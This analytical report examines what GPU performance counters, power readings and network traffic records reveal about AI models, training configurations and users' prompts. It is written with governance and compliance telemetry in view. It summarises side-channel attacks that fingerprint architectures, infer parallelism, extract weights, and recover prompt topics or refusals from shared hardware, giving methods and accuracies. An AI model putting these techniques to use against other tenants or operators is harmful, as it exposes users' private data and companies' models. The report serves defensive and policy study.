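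Precise timing can narrow the choice further. In July 2026, researchers described an attack that models how long a GPU should take to generate a token, given a model's width and its number of layers and attention heads, then searches for the configurations that best match the observed delay. For models in Meta's Llama family, the ten best guesses included a nearly correct configuration over 90 percent of the time. This narrows the possibilities meaningfully, but the test is lenient because it allows ten guesses and accepts a near match.

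### What survives at one reading a second

ReverseCNN, the magnetic attacks and the method of Hu and colleagues all depend on distinguishing one layer or kernel from the next, so none of them would work on one-second averages.

The recipient could still estimate a model's size from bytes per step on a steady load, because the estimate uses an average. Without knowing the number format, the recipient would be uncertain by a factor of two to four, and cached context could add a similar error. A change of model would be easier to detect. If traffic per step suddenly halves while users' habits stay the same, the company has probably switched to a smaller model or a smaller number format.

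Matching against a list of known models would probably also work at one reading a second. Chaudhuri and colleagues first aimed for 10 or 100 readings a second, but the recordings were very short and showed no clear pattern. They then tried for one reading a second, but the slowest rate they could achieve was seven. The models differed in overall power and in how quickly they warmed the card over two minutes. Both differences should still be visible in 120 readings instead of about 840. However, the researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before every recording and ran each model continuously, while a commercial server's load rises and falls with its users.

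*A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023) describes an attack that predicts architectures from aggregate GPU profiles, with no record of how activity changed over time. This is another reason not to assume that averages are safe, but aggregates vary in detail. A profile that gives the total time spent on each type of kernel reveals much more about a model than one average for the whole chip.

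A company running a well-known open model should expect that anyone who receives once-a-second readings could identify the model at least some of the time. If the architecture is unpublished, those readings would reveal the model's approximate size, and perhaps when it changed, but not its layer-by-layer design. Readings for individual kernels would remove most of that protection.

### Weights are much harder to extract

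A chip moves the same number of bytes whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.9, so traffic volumes normally reveal nothing about the weight's value. Maia and colleagues likewise found that the magnetic signal they measured depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers involved. But some chips save bandwidth by leaving out zeros, so the amount of data they write depends on the results of the calculation. ReverseCNN showed that this could leak information about weights.

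Other attempts to extract weights measure power or radio emissions so finely that bits flipping inside the chip affect the signal. Codebreakers have long used this approach to recover encryption keys. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well it transfers to neural networks by simulating an attacker who already knew the architecture and received a noiseless signal. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces, or recorded runs, to find the whole key for AES, a standard cipher, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image network with about 550,000 weights.

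Rounding is one reason weights are hard to recover. A network adds up long lists of products, and when the running total is large, rounding may erase the effect of a tiny change in one weight, so that two neighboring values produce identical signals. Also, unlike ciphers, which scramble their input, networks discard detail as they process it. Deeper layers therefore receive less varied data, which gives the attacker fewer ways to tell possible weights apart.

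A thief might accept a copy that works about as well as the original. That took 5,000 noise-free traces for the eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 traces, which cost over $5,000 in computing, were too few. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. With a realistic amount of noise and 12.24 million traces, the team recovered about a third of the 864 weights in the first layer of another image network and roughly five of the 288 in the second.

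Newer chips still emit useful signals. In *Kraken*, Horvath (2026) studied leakage from tensor cores, detected a GPU's emissions from a meter away through glass, and did an exploratory analysis of weight leakage from language models. But telemetry like Fleet Intelligence's contains far less information than those emissions, and exporting it would not reveal a model's weights. A chip that sent 30 readings every second for a year would send about 950 million numbers, each an average over a vast number of operations, while the model in the example has 8.4 billion parameters.

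### What timing reveals about users

Timing can expose a model's users as well as the company that built it. *Telekine*, a 2020 paper, describes an attack that classified the images in a user's requests from GPU kernel timing alone. Hardware encryption would not prevent this, because the timing depends on the image even when the observer can't read it. Gu and colleagues, whose attack works across GPU partitions, also say that the pattern of kernel launches from a running language model is correlated with sensitive information. The time-slice attack could also identify which of 200 websites a user had opened in Chrome, with over 90 percent accuracy on the first guess.

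Radio emissions can reveal some of a prompt's text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports using them to recover the meaning of prompts given to language models running on local devices. Every prompt in this narrow test asked the model to say "hello" followed by a secret word, and the paper reports recovering that exact word in 88.7 percent of recordings. The reconstruction software had never trained on that phrasing, though, so it was not repeating a memorized sentence.

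None of these attacks would work on a chip-wide average taken once a second, which would reveal little about users beyond how busy the service was. But a log of when each kernel started and finished records the timing that the *Telekine* attack used. A cloud company that exported such logs could expose its tenants' users along with its tenants' models.

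## What does traffic between chips reveal about how a model is trained?

Memory traffic depends mainly on a model's architecture. Traffic between chips also depends on the parallelism configuration, which is how the training work is split across chips. Engineers at Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud have built systems that infer this configuration from network measurements, without the customer's help. The same measurements can give a good estimate of the model's size.

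### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each GPU trains its own copy of the model on different data. The GPUs then sum their gradients in an all-reduce, where each GPU contributes a table of numbers about as large as the model and gets back the total.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few consecutive layers. A GPU sends its activations to the next one and later receives gradients back from it. Engineers split each batch into micro-batches and send them through one after another so that the later GPUs don't sit idle. This divides the same total amount of data into more, smaller messages.

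Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across a group of GPUs. Each GPU then has only part of the layer's result, so the group must combine the parts by all-reduce, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Engineers usually keep each group inside one server, where NVLink is fast enough for this traffic.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's activations travel to the GPU with the chosen expert and back, an exchange called an all-to-all.

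*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the traffic for a small language model with 128 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. Eight GPUs train it with two-byte numbers, in batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The expert row assumes activations of the same size, with one expert per token.

| Parallelism | Who exchanges data | Size of each exchange | How often |
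|---|---|---|---|
| Data | GPUs with copies of the same parameters | 256 MB | Once per training step |
| Pipeline | GPUs with neighboring layers | 50 MB | Once in each direction per batch |
| Tensor | GPUs that share a layer | 50 MB | Four times per layer per batch |
| Expert | GPUs with different experts | About 44 MB sent by each GPU | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer per batch |

Large runs combine several of these methods. Runs that train on very long texts may add context parallelism, which *RAPID-LLM* (2025) describes as giving different ranges of tokens to different groups of GPUs. The groups then exchange some intermediate results of the attention step.

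In *CASSINI*, Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella (2023) measured the network traffic of several GPT models on servers with one GPU each, and each way of dividing the training work produced a distinct pattern. With data parallelism, the link was almost idle during the forward pass and busy during the backward pass and the all-reduce. A two-stage pipeline produced three small peaks in the forward pass, one for each piece of the batch. Tensor parallelism kept the link at about half its capacity through both passes, with a short pause while the servers loaded new data. A run that combined all three had six bursts per step. Each pattern repeated for as long as the training settings stayed the same, so a lasting change in the pattern probably means the engineers have changed something.

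### Rebuilding a training run from network records

Customers of large training platforms often don't tell the operator how they have set up their runs, which makes it hard for the operator to find out why a run has slowed down. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong dealt with this on a commercial platform. The operator knew which machines each tenant rented, but not how many jobs ran on them or how the tenant had divided each job.

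LLMPrism needs only flow records, which operators commonly collect from their network switches. A flow record lists a transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through, but not the data itself.

LLMPrism first groups GPUs into jobs. GPUs in different jobs don't need to communicate, so any two that exchange data must belong to the same job. But the switches don't record NVLink traffic inside a server, so a job that uses eight GPUs in each of 100 servers could look like eight jobs that each use one GPU per server. LLMPrism corrects for this by merging groups that occupy exactly the same servers, although this would presumably also merge two separate jobs that shared all their servers.

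Next, LLMPrism finds the boundaries between training steps. Transfers within a step follow each other closely, and a longer gap comes before the next step. LLMPrism uses a statistical test to detect these changes in gap length.

LLMPrism then distinguishes pipeline parallelism from data parallelism by flow size. Adjacent pipeline stages repeatedly send messages of the same size, because every micro-batch has the same dimensions. Gradient exchanges are much larger, and the training software splits them into flows of several sizes. LLMPrism labels two GPUs a pipeline pair if the traffic between them usually has only one flow size per step, and a data-parallel pair otherwise.

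This rule mislabels some data-parallel pairs, so the system adds a consistency check. If GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then all three hold the same parameters, and a pipeline label on any pair of them must be wrong.

Finally, LLMPrism rebuilds a timeline for each GPU. Every training step ends with a gradient exchange, so the system uses these exchanges to separate the steps. It treats the gaps between transfers as computing time.

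Jiang and colleagues tested three parts of this separately:

- **Jobs.** From one minute of records on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism identified 19 training jobs, and the researchers checked the result by hand with the tenants.
- **Parallelism.** On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of records was enough to label 100 percent of the communicating pairs correctly. Without the consistency check, accuracy was 96 percent after one minute and 99.6 percent after ten.
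- **Timeline.** On one 1,024-GPU job, the error was within 0.3 percent of the timings from PyTorch's own profiler.

The researchers tested only internal tenants because they couldn't get other customers' configurations to check their results against. Five jobs is a small sample, though the jobs included different models and some used memory-saving methods. None of the tenants was trying to hide anything. A tenant who padded every message to the same size might well defeat the flow-size rule, though the job would run somewhat slower.

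The perfect score is also for a narrow task, choosing between two labels. But an observer who has the labels can calculate much of the remaining configuration. If a 1,024-GPU job has 16 copies of the model and eight pipeline stages, each stage of each copy has 1,024 ÷ (16 × 8) = 8 GPUs. If those eight GPUs are in one server, they are probably sharing layers by tensor parallelism, even though the switches carried no traffic between them.

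As with memory traffic, encryption alone would not prevent these inferences, and a cloud company can make them without telemetry from the chips.

### Calculating the model's size from its gradients

Jiang and colleagues used flow sizes to sort transfers, but the sizes can also show how large a model is.

A common way to sum large gradients is the ring all-reduce. Suppose N chips each hold a gradient table of M bytes. They cut it into N equal pieces and pass the pieces around a ring. Each chip adds its own numbers as a piece goes by, until every chip has the finished sum for one piece. The finished pieces then go around the ring again so that everybody gets all of them. In each of the two rounds, a chip sends N − 1 pieces of M/N bytes, so altogether:

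bytes sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M

If 64 chips each send 31.5 GB per step, M, the total size of the gradients, is 31.5 ÷ (2 × 63/64), or 16 GB. At two bytes per gradient, the model has 8 billion parameters.

An observer who didn't know the number of chips could still estimate the size of the gradient table fairly closely. The multiplier is 1.75 for eight chips and approaches 2 for very large groups, so 31.5 GB means a gradient table of between 15.75 and 18 GB for any group of eight or more. Dividing an hour's total traffic by the number of steps in that hour also gives 31.5 GB, so the observer doesn't have to catch the burst as it happens.

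Some chips may send more data than others if the software passes the gradients along a tree instead of a ring. Avesani and colleagues show that the average per chip is the same with either method, so adding up the traffic from the whole group is safer than measuring a single chip.

The number format matters more. The same 16 GB would mean 4 billion parameters at four bytes per gradient, or 16 billion at one byte. Similarly, if the software compresses the gradients to a quarter of their usual size before sending them, the estimate will be four times too low.

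**Sharding.** Training needs memory for gradients, activations and optimizer state as well as the parameters. Avesani and colleagues say the total is often four to ten times the size of the model, which would be 64 to 160 GB here. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so many companies shard some of this data, which means each chip stores only part of it and fetches the rest when needed.

Sharding the optimizer state and gradients changes the timing of the traffic but hardly affects its volume. Sharding the parameters too raises the volume to about 1.5 times the usual, because the chips must collect the missing parameters before the forward pass and again before the backward pass. Traffic of 31.5 GB per chip would then mean about 5.3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. An observer with detailed timing data could spot the difference, since ordinary data parallelism sends almost nothing during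 the forward pass.

Tensor and pipeline parallelism split a model across chips, so each chip holds only a share of the parameters and exchanges gradients only for that share. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model trains on 256 GPUs, arranged as eight copies with four pipeline stages each and eight GPUs per stage. Each GPU holds 1/32 of the model, or 500 MB of gradients, and sends 875 MB per step. Someone who saw only the 875 MB might think the model had 250 million parameters. Correcting that estimate requires working out the arrangement, as LLMPrism does, and multiplying by 32.

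### What a pipeline message can and can't show

The size of a pipeline message is the product of four numbers:

bytes = sequences per micro-batch × tokens per sequence × model width × bytes per number

The size of a message between chips isn't enough to determine a model's width or the number and length of its training sequences, because different combinations can produce messages of the same size. For example, a 134 MB message holds about 67 million two-byte numbers. It could come from four sequences of 4,096 tokens in a model with a width of 4,096, one sequence of 8,192 tokens at a width of 8,192, or two sequences of 2,048 tokens at a width of 16,384.

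Combining the message size with the parameter count helps a lot in estimating the model's width. In a textbook transformer, 8 billion parameters make about 40 layers at a width of 4,096, ten layers at 8,192, or two and a half at 16,384. Forty layers is by far the most plausible. At that width, the message's 67 million values represent about 16,400 tokens (67 million ÷ 4,096), which could be four sequences of 4,096 tokens or eight of 2,048.

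Despite that uncertainty, the observer can estimate how much data the company is using. If each pipeline carries 32 such messages forward per step and there are eight copies of the model, one step covers about 4.2 million tokens. Over 500,000 steps, the model would train on 2.1 trillion tokens.

These messages contain activations, so sharding the parameters doesn't change them, but splitting or compressing the activations makes them smaller. With context parallelism across four groups, each message has a quarter of the tokens. The eight GPUs that share a stage may also each send an eighth of the message instead of a full copy. Compressing activations from 16 to 8 bits halves the message. Any of these would make the observer's estimate of tokens or width too low.

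NVLink counters could reveal the tensor parallelism that LLMPrism can't detect. In the example, eight GPUs combine a 134 MB table four times per layer for every micro-batch. By the ring formula, each GPU sends 235 MB each time, or about 30 GB per layer over 32 micro-batches. If a GPU's NVLink counter rises by 300 GB per step, its stage has ten layers, and the four stages together have 40. This calculation only divides totals, so it would work with infrequent readings if the observer knew the number of steps.

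Some runs save memory by discarding activations and computing them again in the backward pass, which repeats the forward exchanges. Each layer then produces six exchanges instead of four, so an observer who assumed four would count 15 layers in a ten-layer model. Newer NVLink switches can also do some of the adding themselves, which reduces the bytes each GPU sends.

### Spying through NVLink

NVIDIA's monitoring service already collects totals of NVLink traffic from customers' chips. Research on attacks gives some idea of what these totals reveal, because another user on the same machine can sometimes measure them too.

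*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev et al., 2024) showed that a program could detect congestion caused by another user by timing its own NVLink transfers. Four molecular simulations produced visibly different patterns of delay. The group's longer study, *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025), also used NVLink's traffic counters. Some count only the user's own traffic, but others count all traffic on the link, including other users'. The researchers could read each link separately by turning off a setting that combines them.

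Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 18 programs running on other GPUs in the same machine. Ten were neural networks in training, mostly for image recognition, and eight were molecular simulations. The best F1 score was 97.8 percent, when the victim used two GPUs on Google's cloud. With eight GPUs it fell to 85.4 percent. With timing alone, the scores were 96.8 percent for two GPUs and 73.4 percent for eight, so blocking access to the counters would not have stopped the attack. As in other fingerprinting tests, though, the classifier only had to choose among programs in its training data. The researchers left extracting layer settings to future work.

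They also found a leak between virtual machines, although they didn't test it on AI models. They rented a server with four GPUs from Google and split it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. The link between the two machines was idle, yet its counter readings followed traffic on a link inside the victim's machine. From those readings, the spy could tell which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with an F1 score of 88.6 percent. NVIDIA's newer drivers can block access to the counters, but the spy could install an older driver on its own machine, and the victim couldn't prevent this.

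The tests covered only the P100 and V100, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from 2016 and 2017. The links in the tested servers run directly from one GPU to another, while newer servers usually connect all their GPUs through switches, which the researchers did not test. The same leak may therefore not exist on an H100.

Zhang and colleagues' test with slower readings does matter for telemetry. At one reading per second, their classifier still scored over 40 percent on the 50 characters, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

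Tenants can also leak information to each other without NVLink. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one tenant's reads from the server's main memory, which slowed down when a tenant on another GPU was using the same memory. From these timings, they could tell whether the other tenant's language model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5 percent. The attack needs sustained traffic, and one commercial-grade setup leaked too little to exploit when its traffic came in bursts.

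### How much detail is enough?

Totals for each link would reveal the most. Even one hourly total for every pair of GPUs would show which pairs communicate, and therefore much of the parallelism configuration. It would also show whether the model is a mixture of experts, since *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) found a different pattern of connections in those models. NVLink totals are less informative on servers with switches, because each link leads to a switch rather than to a particular GPU.

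International inspectors might collect records of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps that would log random samples of the data that chips exchange. Tapping NVLink would be very difficult, but tapping network cards or switches would be more practical. If the operator encrypted the data, inspectors could lose the contents but would probably still have the sizes and times that LLMPrism uses.

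Traffic totals for each chip don't show where the data went, but they can still reveal how a training job is configured. SkeletonHunter is Alibaba Cloud's system for finding network faults on a platform with over 40,000 GPUs. It needs the arrangement of each customer's job to choose which network paths to test, and it infers that arrangement from one throughput reading per second for each network card. Each GPU generally has its own card.

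GPUs in the same position in different copies of a model do the same work at the same time, so their traffic rises and falls together. SkeletonHunter breaks each GPU's traffic readings down into frequencies and groups the GPUs with similar patterns. It favors groups of equal size and never puts two GPUs from one server in the same group. The number of GPUs in a group equals the number of copies of the model, so if a 512-GPU job has groups of eight, each copy occupies 64 GPUs. The order in which the traffic bursts begin gives the order of the pipeline stages.

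Liu and colleagues report that 98.2 percent of the network failures the system flagged were real. This tests the inferred configurations only indirectly, since a system can find faults even when it has inferred a job's configuration imperfectly. Training steps on Alibaba's platform typically last about 30 seconds, long enough for one-second readings to show how traffic changes within a step. In the 256-GPU example, a step would take about two seconds on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. One-second readings would blur most of that pattern, and one-minute averages would hide it in both cases.

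A single traffic total for the whole cluster doesn't show how the chips are grouped. If the cluster runs one job, the total still shows the run schedule. It might also distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that training exchanges gradients about as large as the model, while inference needs to exchange only input and output tokens if each group of chips holds a complete model. But a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips also exchanges data between them during inference. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) puts those transfers at a few megabytes per operation, and a busy service performs many operations, so heavy traffic alone doesn't prove that a cluster is training.

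Measuring only the data center's connection to the outside world would reveal even less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a secure gateway at that point, though it would capture the traffic itself for later checks, not just count bytes. In the 256-GPU example, the chips send each other 224 GB of gradients per step, while the 4.2 million tokens of training text take up about 17 MB at four bytes each. If the whole run happens inside one data center, none of the gradient traffic crosses the gateway. A byte count there would not reveal the parallelism configuration, but it could show a 16 GB file leaving when the company copies out the finished model.

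## What do performance counters show about number formats, sparsity and custom code?

Bytes of traffic give only a rough estimate of a model's size, because one number can take up from half a byte to four bytes. Counters on the arithmetic units can often show which format a customer uses. Readings for individual kernels can show much more. In one experiment, they showed which illness a user had asked about.

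### Number formats

NVIDIA's tensor cores run different instructions for different number formats, and NVIDIA exports separate readings for the share of cycles spent on integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor work. A model training in a 16-bit format shows up almost entirely in the half-precision reading, while a chatbot running on 8-bit integers raises the integer one. Double-precision tensor work suggests a scientific simulation, since AI models rarely use 64-bit numbers. A training run usually keeps the same formats for weeks, so even an hourly average would reveal them.

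An H100 can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit ones. The field list has no separate reading for either of these newer formats and doesn't specify where the chip counts work that uses them. It describes the half-precision reading in terms of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16.

An observer can work out the format despite that gap. Another reading covers tensor activity of any kind, so if it is 0.4 while the three specific readings are near zero, the customer must be using a format that none of the three covers. If the half-precision reading does include 8-bit work, the observer can check how fast the work runs, because an H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

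Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model trains on 256 H100s with 4.2 million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, each chip does about 790 trillion operations per step. That keeps its tensor cores busy for 0.8 seconds in a 16-bit format or 0.4 seconds in an 8-bit one. If a step lasts two seconds, the average tensor reading is 0.4 for the 16-bit format and 0.2 for the 8-bit one.

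This works only if the observer knows the model's size, and estimating the size from gradient traffic requires assuming a format for the gradients. A reading of 0.2 would also fit a 4-billion-parameter model that multiplies in 16 bits and sends its gradients in 32 bits. Memory use and power draw might help distinguish the two cases.

Storage and arithmetic can use different formats too. Many companies store a finished model's weights as 4-bit numbers and convert them to 16 bits just before multiplying. The tensor core counters then show half-precision work, and an observer who assumed the weights were stored in that format would underestimate the number of parameters by a factor of four. But the conversion adds work for the general arithmetic units, so an unusually high integer reading from those units could reveal it.

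Smaller number formats can save a lot of money by speeding up matrix multiplication. If matrix multiplication takes up 60 percent of a training run, doubling its speed shortens the run by 30 percent, which would save about $30 million on a $100 million run. But smaller formats round numbers more coarsely, and the errors can slow down training or ruin it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published one solution in December 2024. It trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit floating-point multiplication but kept sensitive parts, such as the attention step, in higher precision. It also scaled numbers in small blocks and regularly moved running totals from the tensor cores to the general units, which add more accurately. In September 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using mostly 4-bit numbers, with nearly the same accuracy as 8-bit training.

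Counters would expose part of such a recipe. The share of tensor work in each format would show roughly how much of the model the engineers had kept in higher precision, and DeepSeek's transfers would raise the measured 32-bit activity on the general units. The counters would not show most of the recipe, which consists of which layers got the extra precision and how the software scaled and rounded the numbers. A rival would mainly learn that 4-bit training had worked at a certain scale, which was more valuable to know before NVIDIA published a method.

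### Sparsity and experts

Engineers can make a model cheaper to run by setting many of its weights to zero. NVIDIA's tensor cores can exploit this if two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip then stores only the other two, plus a 2-bit position for each, and multiplies up to twice as fast. At 16 bits per weight, a group of four takes 36 bits instead of 64. Traffic of 16.75 billion bytes per step could therefore come from either 8.4 billion ordinary weights or 14.9 billion weights, half of them zero.

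NVIDIA's list of exported metrics has no field for sparse multiplication, so someone who received only averages would struggle to distinguish it from dense multiplication. A profile of each kernel would probably distinguish them, since sparse multiplication has its own instructions. A GPU normally multiplies irregularly scattered zeros like any other number, so they don't change the counts.

A mixture of experts is easier to detect because it stores far more parameters than it uses per token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small open model, has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token, according to *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025). At two bytes each, the parameters fill about 33 GB of memory. An ordinary model of that size would do about 33 billion operations per token, but this one does fewer than 6 billion. An observer who knew the memory use, the tensor activity and the number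 of tokens could detect this difference.

On inference servers, the memory reading is often useless for detecting sparsity, because the software reserves most of the free memory for cached context when it starts. Training gives better evidence because the gradients cover every parameter, while the amount of tensor work depends only on the parameters in use.

### How expert use can reveal a prompt

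Ding and colleagues used GPU readings to infer what people had typed. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 layers with 64 experts each, and each of these layers sends every token to six of its experts. The experts specialize, so prompts about different subjects load them differently. Loads differed significantly for 353 of the 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

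When the model reads a prompt, the software sorts the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. The GPU uses more threads for an expert with more tokens. The researchers used NVIDIA's Nsight profiler on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU to count the threads in a kernel that runs once per expert. The counts correlated with the experts' true token loads at 0.993.

They then trained a classifier on the loads from 8,000 prompts based on health records, and tested it on 2,000 more. Some prompts were a fixed template filled in with details from the records, and others were free-form text written by a language model. The classifier had to pick the right illness out of 116, so a random guess would be right 0.9 percent of the time. The scores below come from loads that the researchers recorded directly in the model's software.

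| Model | Experts per layer | Short prompts in a fixed template | Short free-form prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 64 | 99.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 100% | 74.4% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 47.3% | 9.5% |

With loads inferred from the GPU readings instead, the classifier scored 99.8 percent for DeepSeek-V2 Lite on the template. On a template it had never seen, it scored 95.4 percent using direct loads. The researchers also reconstructed 82.5 percent of the tokens in the model's replies on the GPU, but that attack timed memory lookups and did not use counters.

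The free-form result better reflects ordinary conversations, and it is still alarming for a medical service. The attack depends on the software running the experts one at a time. Many commercial servers process all the experts in a single launch, which would hide the individual counts, and they mix tokens from many users in one batch. The attacker also needs examples of how the model responds to known prompts. Collecting them took the researchers about an hour for an open model. For a secret model, someone who received the logs might be able to collect them by opening an account and sending test prompts.

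A log of every kernel's launch size would contain the numbers that this attack used, even if it included no prompt, weight or name.

### Recognizing a kernel, judging it and copying it

Two kernels can compute the same result and produce very different counter readings. In textbook attention, each head builds a table with a score for every pair of tokens. With 8,192 tokens and two bytes per score, the table takes 134 million bytes. A straightforward program writes this table to memory and reads it back, then does the same with the adjusted scores. On an H100, those transfers take about 160 microseconds, while the multiplications take about 35 microseconds if the head uses 128 numbers per token. The tensor cores are therefore busy at most about a fifth of the time.

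FlashAttention, a public kernel from 2022, works through the table in small blocks that never leave the chip. This cuts the memory traffic to about 8 million bytes and allows much higher tensor activity. An observer who saw a lot of attention work with so little memory traffic could tell that the kernel used a method like this.

Occupancy gives a clue about how engineers built a custom kernel. Each SM on an H100 has room for 64 warps and 65,536 registers, small storage slots for the numbers in use. If every thread uses 168 registers, only 12 warps fit, and occupancy can't exceed 0.19. A reading of 0.19 suggests that each thread uses many registers, although a shortage of other on-chip memory could produce the same figure. Averages over a full second mix thousands of kernel launches, so a custom kernel stands out only if it makes up a large part of the workload.

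An observer can recognize a public kernel by running it and comparing the readings. *InferNet* (2023) describes an attack that matches whole networks this way, using kernel names and aggregate readings. With a complete profile, the attack correctly identified all 90 architectures it covered, including language models. Kernel names help a lot because those in NVIDIA's libraries often include the number format and block size. Even without names, the sequence of kernels reveals a lot about the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes the precise order and layout of a model's mathematical operations as essentially its architecture. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses comparison for defense, checking a kernel's behavior against a trusted reference run to detect tampering.

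A secret kernel won't match any known profile, but counter readings can still show how efficient it is. FlashAttention-3, published in 2024, reaches about 75 percent of an H100's peak speed. If a company's own kernel did the same job at 90 percent, a rival who saw the readings would learn that attention could run 20 percent faster than the public version. The memory traffic and occupancy would also suggest which methods to try.

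There is much less evidence that anyone could copy the kernel, and none of these studies reconstructed a kernel's code from its counters. Many different programs could produce the same totals, because the totals omit the order of the instructions and how threads share data. *Optimas* (2026) collected more than 1,200 counters with Nsight Compute and also linked sampled instructions to lines of source code. But that link requires a program compiled with line information and gives only a line's location, so a rival would still need the source.

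*Optimas* feeds such readings to a language model, which suggests how to speed up the code. A rival could try something similar by having a model write kernels until one matched the secret kernel's profile. That might work, but the rival would be reinventing the kernel with a known target and might end up with a different design.

### Checking a model's size with 24 counters

*Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) uses per-kernel counters to check a model's size without access to its weights. The number of operations in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's width, and the number of these multiplications depends on how many layers it has. The software can test whether a cloud company is running a model at least as large as it promised, and whether a model exceeds a size limit when the operator has split its layers into smaller pieces to avoid detection.

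The team's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, covers an H100 and two consumer GPUs. It tests claimed model sizes that are 25 percent above or below the true size. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that Wave could also distinguish model families with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel. Collecting those counters made the workload 13 to 54 times slower.

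No company would accept that slowdown in normal service, but one could tolerate it during a short spot check. The repository's data for the minimum-size test covers only two generated tokens per run. Simpler measurements also cause much less slowdown. Ding and colleagues needed only the number of threads per launch, and collecting it slowed their model by 7.9 percent.

Wave's full title describes it as "privacy-preserving" oversight. That is fair for weights and prompts, but Wave protects the model's architecture less. To check a size limit, the software searches for model dimensions that fit the readings, and a competitor with the same readings could do the same.

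### Clues about training data

The most striking claims about training data come from CPUs, not GPUs. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied Intel server processors with a built-in AI unit called AMX, which powers down in stages when idle. A spy program on the same core can time its own AMX instruction, and a fast response means another program used the unit recently.

Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Researchers detected these early stops and used them to tell whether a given input was in a transformer's training data, with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. They also identified which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen, with 100 percent accuracy. The attack relies on timing, not on performance counters, and works only if the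 model does different work for different inputs.

In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) studied models that do the same work whatever the input. Using over 290 counters on Intel processors, they separated text resembling the training data from other text with 98 percent accuracy. The signal comes mainly from the table in which a model looks up each token. Common words tend to have low token numbers and sit close together in the table, while rare words are spread out, so the processor has to search for more memory addresses when it reads them. In one test this added only about 20 searches over 52 million clock cycles, too few to noticeably change the running time.

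The 98 percent figure doesn't show that a model trained on a particular document, because the counters may mostly measure how familiar the vocabulary is. In some tests, the "other" text was a string of random tokens. In others, the researchers compared health-research records with emails from the energy company Enron, after fitting the system that numbers the words to one of the two collections. A further test compared *New York Times* articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, but the paper gives the drop in one type of memory read as 56 percent in the text and about 90 percent in a caption.

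GPUs expose far fewer counters than these processors, and *TRANSCOPE* mentions a GPU attack on image models, GhostTrace, that was less accurate. A more basic obstacle is that a regulator who receives readings from a training run doesn't know which text each reading belongs to. In both studies, the investigator knows which input the model is processing and measures how the hardware responds, so the regulator could not use these methods to find out whether the company had trained on a particular book.

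### Why administrator-only access doesn't solve the problem

*Rendered Insecure*, a 2018 paper, described several attacks. In one, a spy program shared a GPU with a neural network and used NVIDIA's performance counters to infer some of the network's internal settings. In another, a spy program identified the websites a user visited and timed keystrokes in a password box. The researchers suggested limiting how often programs could read the counters or how precise the readings were. NVIDIA responded to the paper by restricting the counters to administrators instead.

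This helps against other users of a shared machine, although they can still read some signals. Any user of a card can read its power draw, which Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify models. Ding and colleagues also write that they did not need administrator rights to use Nsight. This may be because the number of threads is part of the launch instruction, so software can record it without reading a hardware counter.

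A monitoring agent needs administrator rights to collect restricted counters, but once it sends the readings to a chipmaker or regulator that has permission to receive them, the setting on the customer's machine no longer protects them. Fewer or less precise readings, the two remedies NVIDIA passed over, would still limit what the recipient could learn. Turning the counters off, as NVIDIA does in confidential computing, would also keep this information from the recipient, but it would leave a regulator with no activity readings to check.

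## How little telemetry does a compliance check need?

Most governance proposals depend on answering one or more of four questions: where a chip is, whether it is training a model, how much computing a run has used, and whether the work matches what the operator declared. The table gives roughly the least data needed to answer each one, assuming the readings are genuine.

| Question | Least data | What the data exposes |
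|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | A signed identity and a few timed messages | Approximate location |
| Is it training? | A few basic readings over several seconds | Type of work, and possibly which well-known model is running |
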